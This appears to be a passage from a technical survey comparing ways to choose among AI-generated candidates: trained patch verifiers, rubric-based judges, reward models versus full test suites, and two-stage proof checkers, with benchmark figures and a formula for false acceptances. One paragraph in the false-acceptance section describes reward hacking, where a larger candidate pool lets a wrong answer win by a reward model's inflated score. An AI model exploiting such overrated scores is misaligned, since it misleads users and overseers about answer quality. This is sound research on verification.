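On 1,340 patches, about half of them correct, R4P classified 72.2% correctly. Its base model scored 61.9% with the same grouping but no training. Among prompted judges, GPT-5 scored 76.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.6%. Training therefore brought a 32-billion-parameter model close to the leading general models, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher. When R4P chose among 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 26.2% for a single patch to 32.8%.

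Prompted judges can improve without training if they have better criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the lists of requirements that gave the best results and weighted each requirement from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked each requirement as met or not met, and a patch's score was the weight of the requirements it met divided by the weight of all the requirements. A patch that meets requirements with weights of 3 and 1 but misses one with a weight of 2 scores 4/6, or 67%.

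The lists also helped with patches from a second generator, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Recovery was 56% with the lists and 41% when GPT-5 judged the patches without them. The study did not include a trained verifier, and R4P chose among different patches, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

The models that wrote these patches are well behind current ones. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025, since updated) reports that systems using Claude Fable 5 solve 80.3% of the harder tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Errors that remain in such models' patches may be harder for any selector to find.

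### Reward models and full test suites

When a program already has a large set of tests, running them all may be the slowest part of choosing among candidates. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much accuracy a system loses by using a faster method. The table shows how often each method chose a correct program from 64 candidates, and how many programs it processed per second on CodeContests. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters.

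| Method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 3 |
| Reward model alone | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 66 |

The researchers' main result is that if a few tests first remove failing programs, using a reward model to choose among the rest is 11.6 times faster than running the full tests and about 8% less accurate in relative terms. Most of this benefit comes from the initial tests. After ten tests, the reward model did 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points better than choosing the most common remaining program on two benchmarks, and 2.4 points worse on HumanEval. It also roughly halved the speed on CodeContests.

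The reward models often gave high scores to programs with small bugs that left the overall structure intact. Among 128 candidates, programs that the tests would remove ranked 65th on average, near the middle. Programs with syntax errors ranked 97th on average, so removing them made little difference to the final choice.

In this study, a program counts as correct if it passes the full tests, so no selector could score higher than the tests themselves. For a new task without tests, a reward model may still be useful, but its low score on CodeContests shows how unreliable it can be on hard problems.

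### Detecting invalid proofs

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language can't be checked by running tests or counting final answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, November 2026) compared a prompted judge with OSVerify, which checks proofs in two stages. One agent divides the proof into parts and flags possible errors. A second agent, the validator, decides whether each error is real and serious. The validator can be an ordinary prompted model or one trained on labelled errors.

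The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it was weak enough for the proofs to be difficult. "Repeated judging" means a judge assessed the same proof 16 times, which is different from majority voting among answers.

| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
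|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Repeated judging | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The single judge scored zero where it rejected too many valid proofs to meet the 5% limit, so the only way to meet the limit was to accept every proof. OSVerify did better than repeated judging even without training. Training the validator raised the score by 19 points on the Putnam problems and 4 on the research problems, but lowered it slightly on Hard2Verify.

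These results measure how well a system detects invalid proofs, not how often it would choose a valid proof from several attempts at the same problem. The exact figures are also uncertain. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which introduced OSVerify, set the rejection thresholds for both OSVerify and repeated judging on the same proofs it used to test them. The three sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allowed two mistaken rejections in the first set and one in each of the others.

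### How false acceptances limit the value of more samples

Accepting even a small share of wrong answers can be a serious problem when correct ones are rare. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 incorrect proofs for two hard olympiad problems and accepted seven (15%). Neither taking the majority of five judgments nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this.

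Suppose a fraction p of candidates are correct, and a verifier accepts a fraction t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones. If the system returns any accepted candidate, the probability that it is correct approaches

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

as the pool grows. The table shows this limit for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates.

| Correct candidates | 15% of wrong ones accepted | 5% accepted | 1% accepted |
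|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 82% | 96% |
| 5% | 24% | 49% | 83% |
| 1% | 6% | 15% | 48% |

More sampling can make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances, because it increases the number of accepted wrong answers along with the number of accepted correct ones. For hard problems, a verifier that accepts 45% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones is therefore better than one that accepts 90% and 5%. If 5% of candidates are correct, about 70% of the answers the first verifier accepts will be correct, compared with 49% for the second, however many candidates are sampled.

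A reward model has no fixed limit of this kind, because the system returns the candidate with the highest score. In a larger pool, the winner usually needs a higher score, as if the verifier had become stricter. This improves the choice if the highest scores mostly go to correct answers. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model greatly overrates. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) describes how increasing N can then make the chosen answer worse even as its score rises, which is a form of reward hacking.

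In *AgentV-RL* (2026), increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 128 improved accuracy on MATH-500 with a trained verifier but not with a prompted model. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.0% with a verifier trained from Qwen3 4B, and fell from 53.0% to 51.0% with a prompted Qwen2.5 7B. These selectors come from different model generations, so training may not explain the whole gap. With 128 candidates, a trained 8B Llama verifier scored 60.6% and a prompted 8B Llama model scored 45.2%.

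### Costs, labels and changing the criteria

A reward model usually needs the least compute of these selectors because it reads each candidate once and writes no text. Judges may need many more calls, as in Guan and Du's tournament, which beat a trained reward model on nearly every task. R4P writes out its reasoning but still takes less than a second per patch on average, while running the tests takes minutes.

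A panel needs a full solution from each member. Ning Liu needed fewer solutions by asking two models first and adding the other two only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 solutions per problem instead of four.

A trained verifier needs labelled examples before anyone can use it. These are easy to collect for mathematics problems with known answers, and Korman's inverse reasoning verifier needs only such answers for training. Labelled examples are harder to collect for software. Xu, Tan and colleagues found that only 28% of otherwise suitable code changes in popular Python projects came with matching tests. Essays and advice usually need human ratings. A prompted judge can be used without labels, but its users need some to check whether it chooses well.

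A small model can be trained as a selector. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to read several candidates and choose one. The trained model consistently beat both majority voting and prompting a model to make the same choice. Its gains were larger and more reliable in mathematics than in code.

Judges are much easier to adapt than reward models. If a software team decides that patches must not add new dependencies, it can add that requirement to the judge's prompt or list of criteria. A reward model would normally need new labelled examples and further training to learn the same preference.
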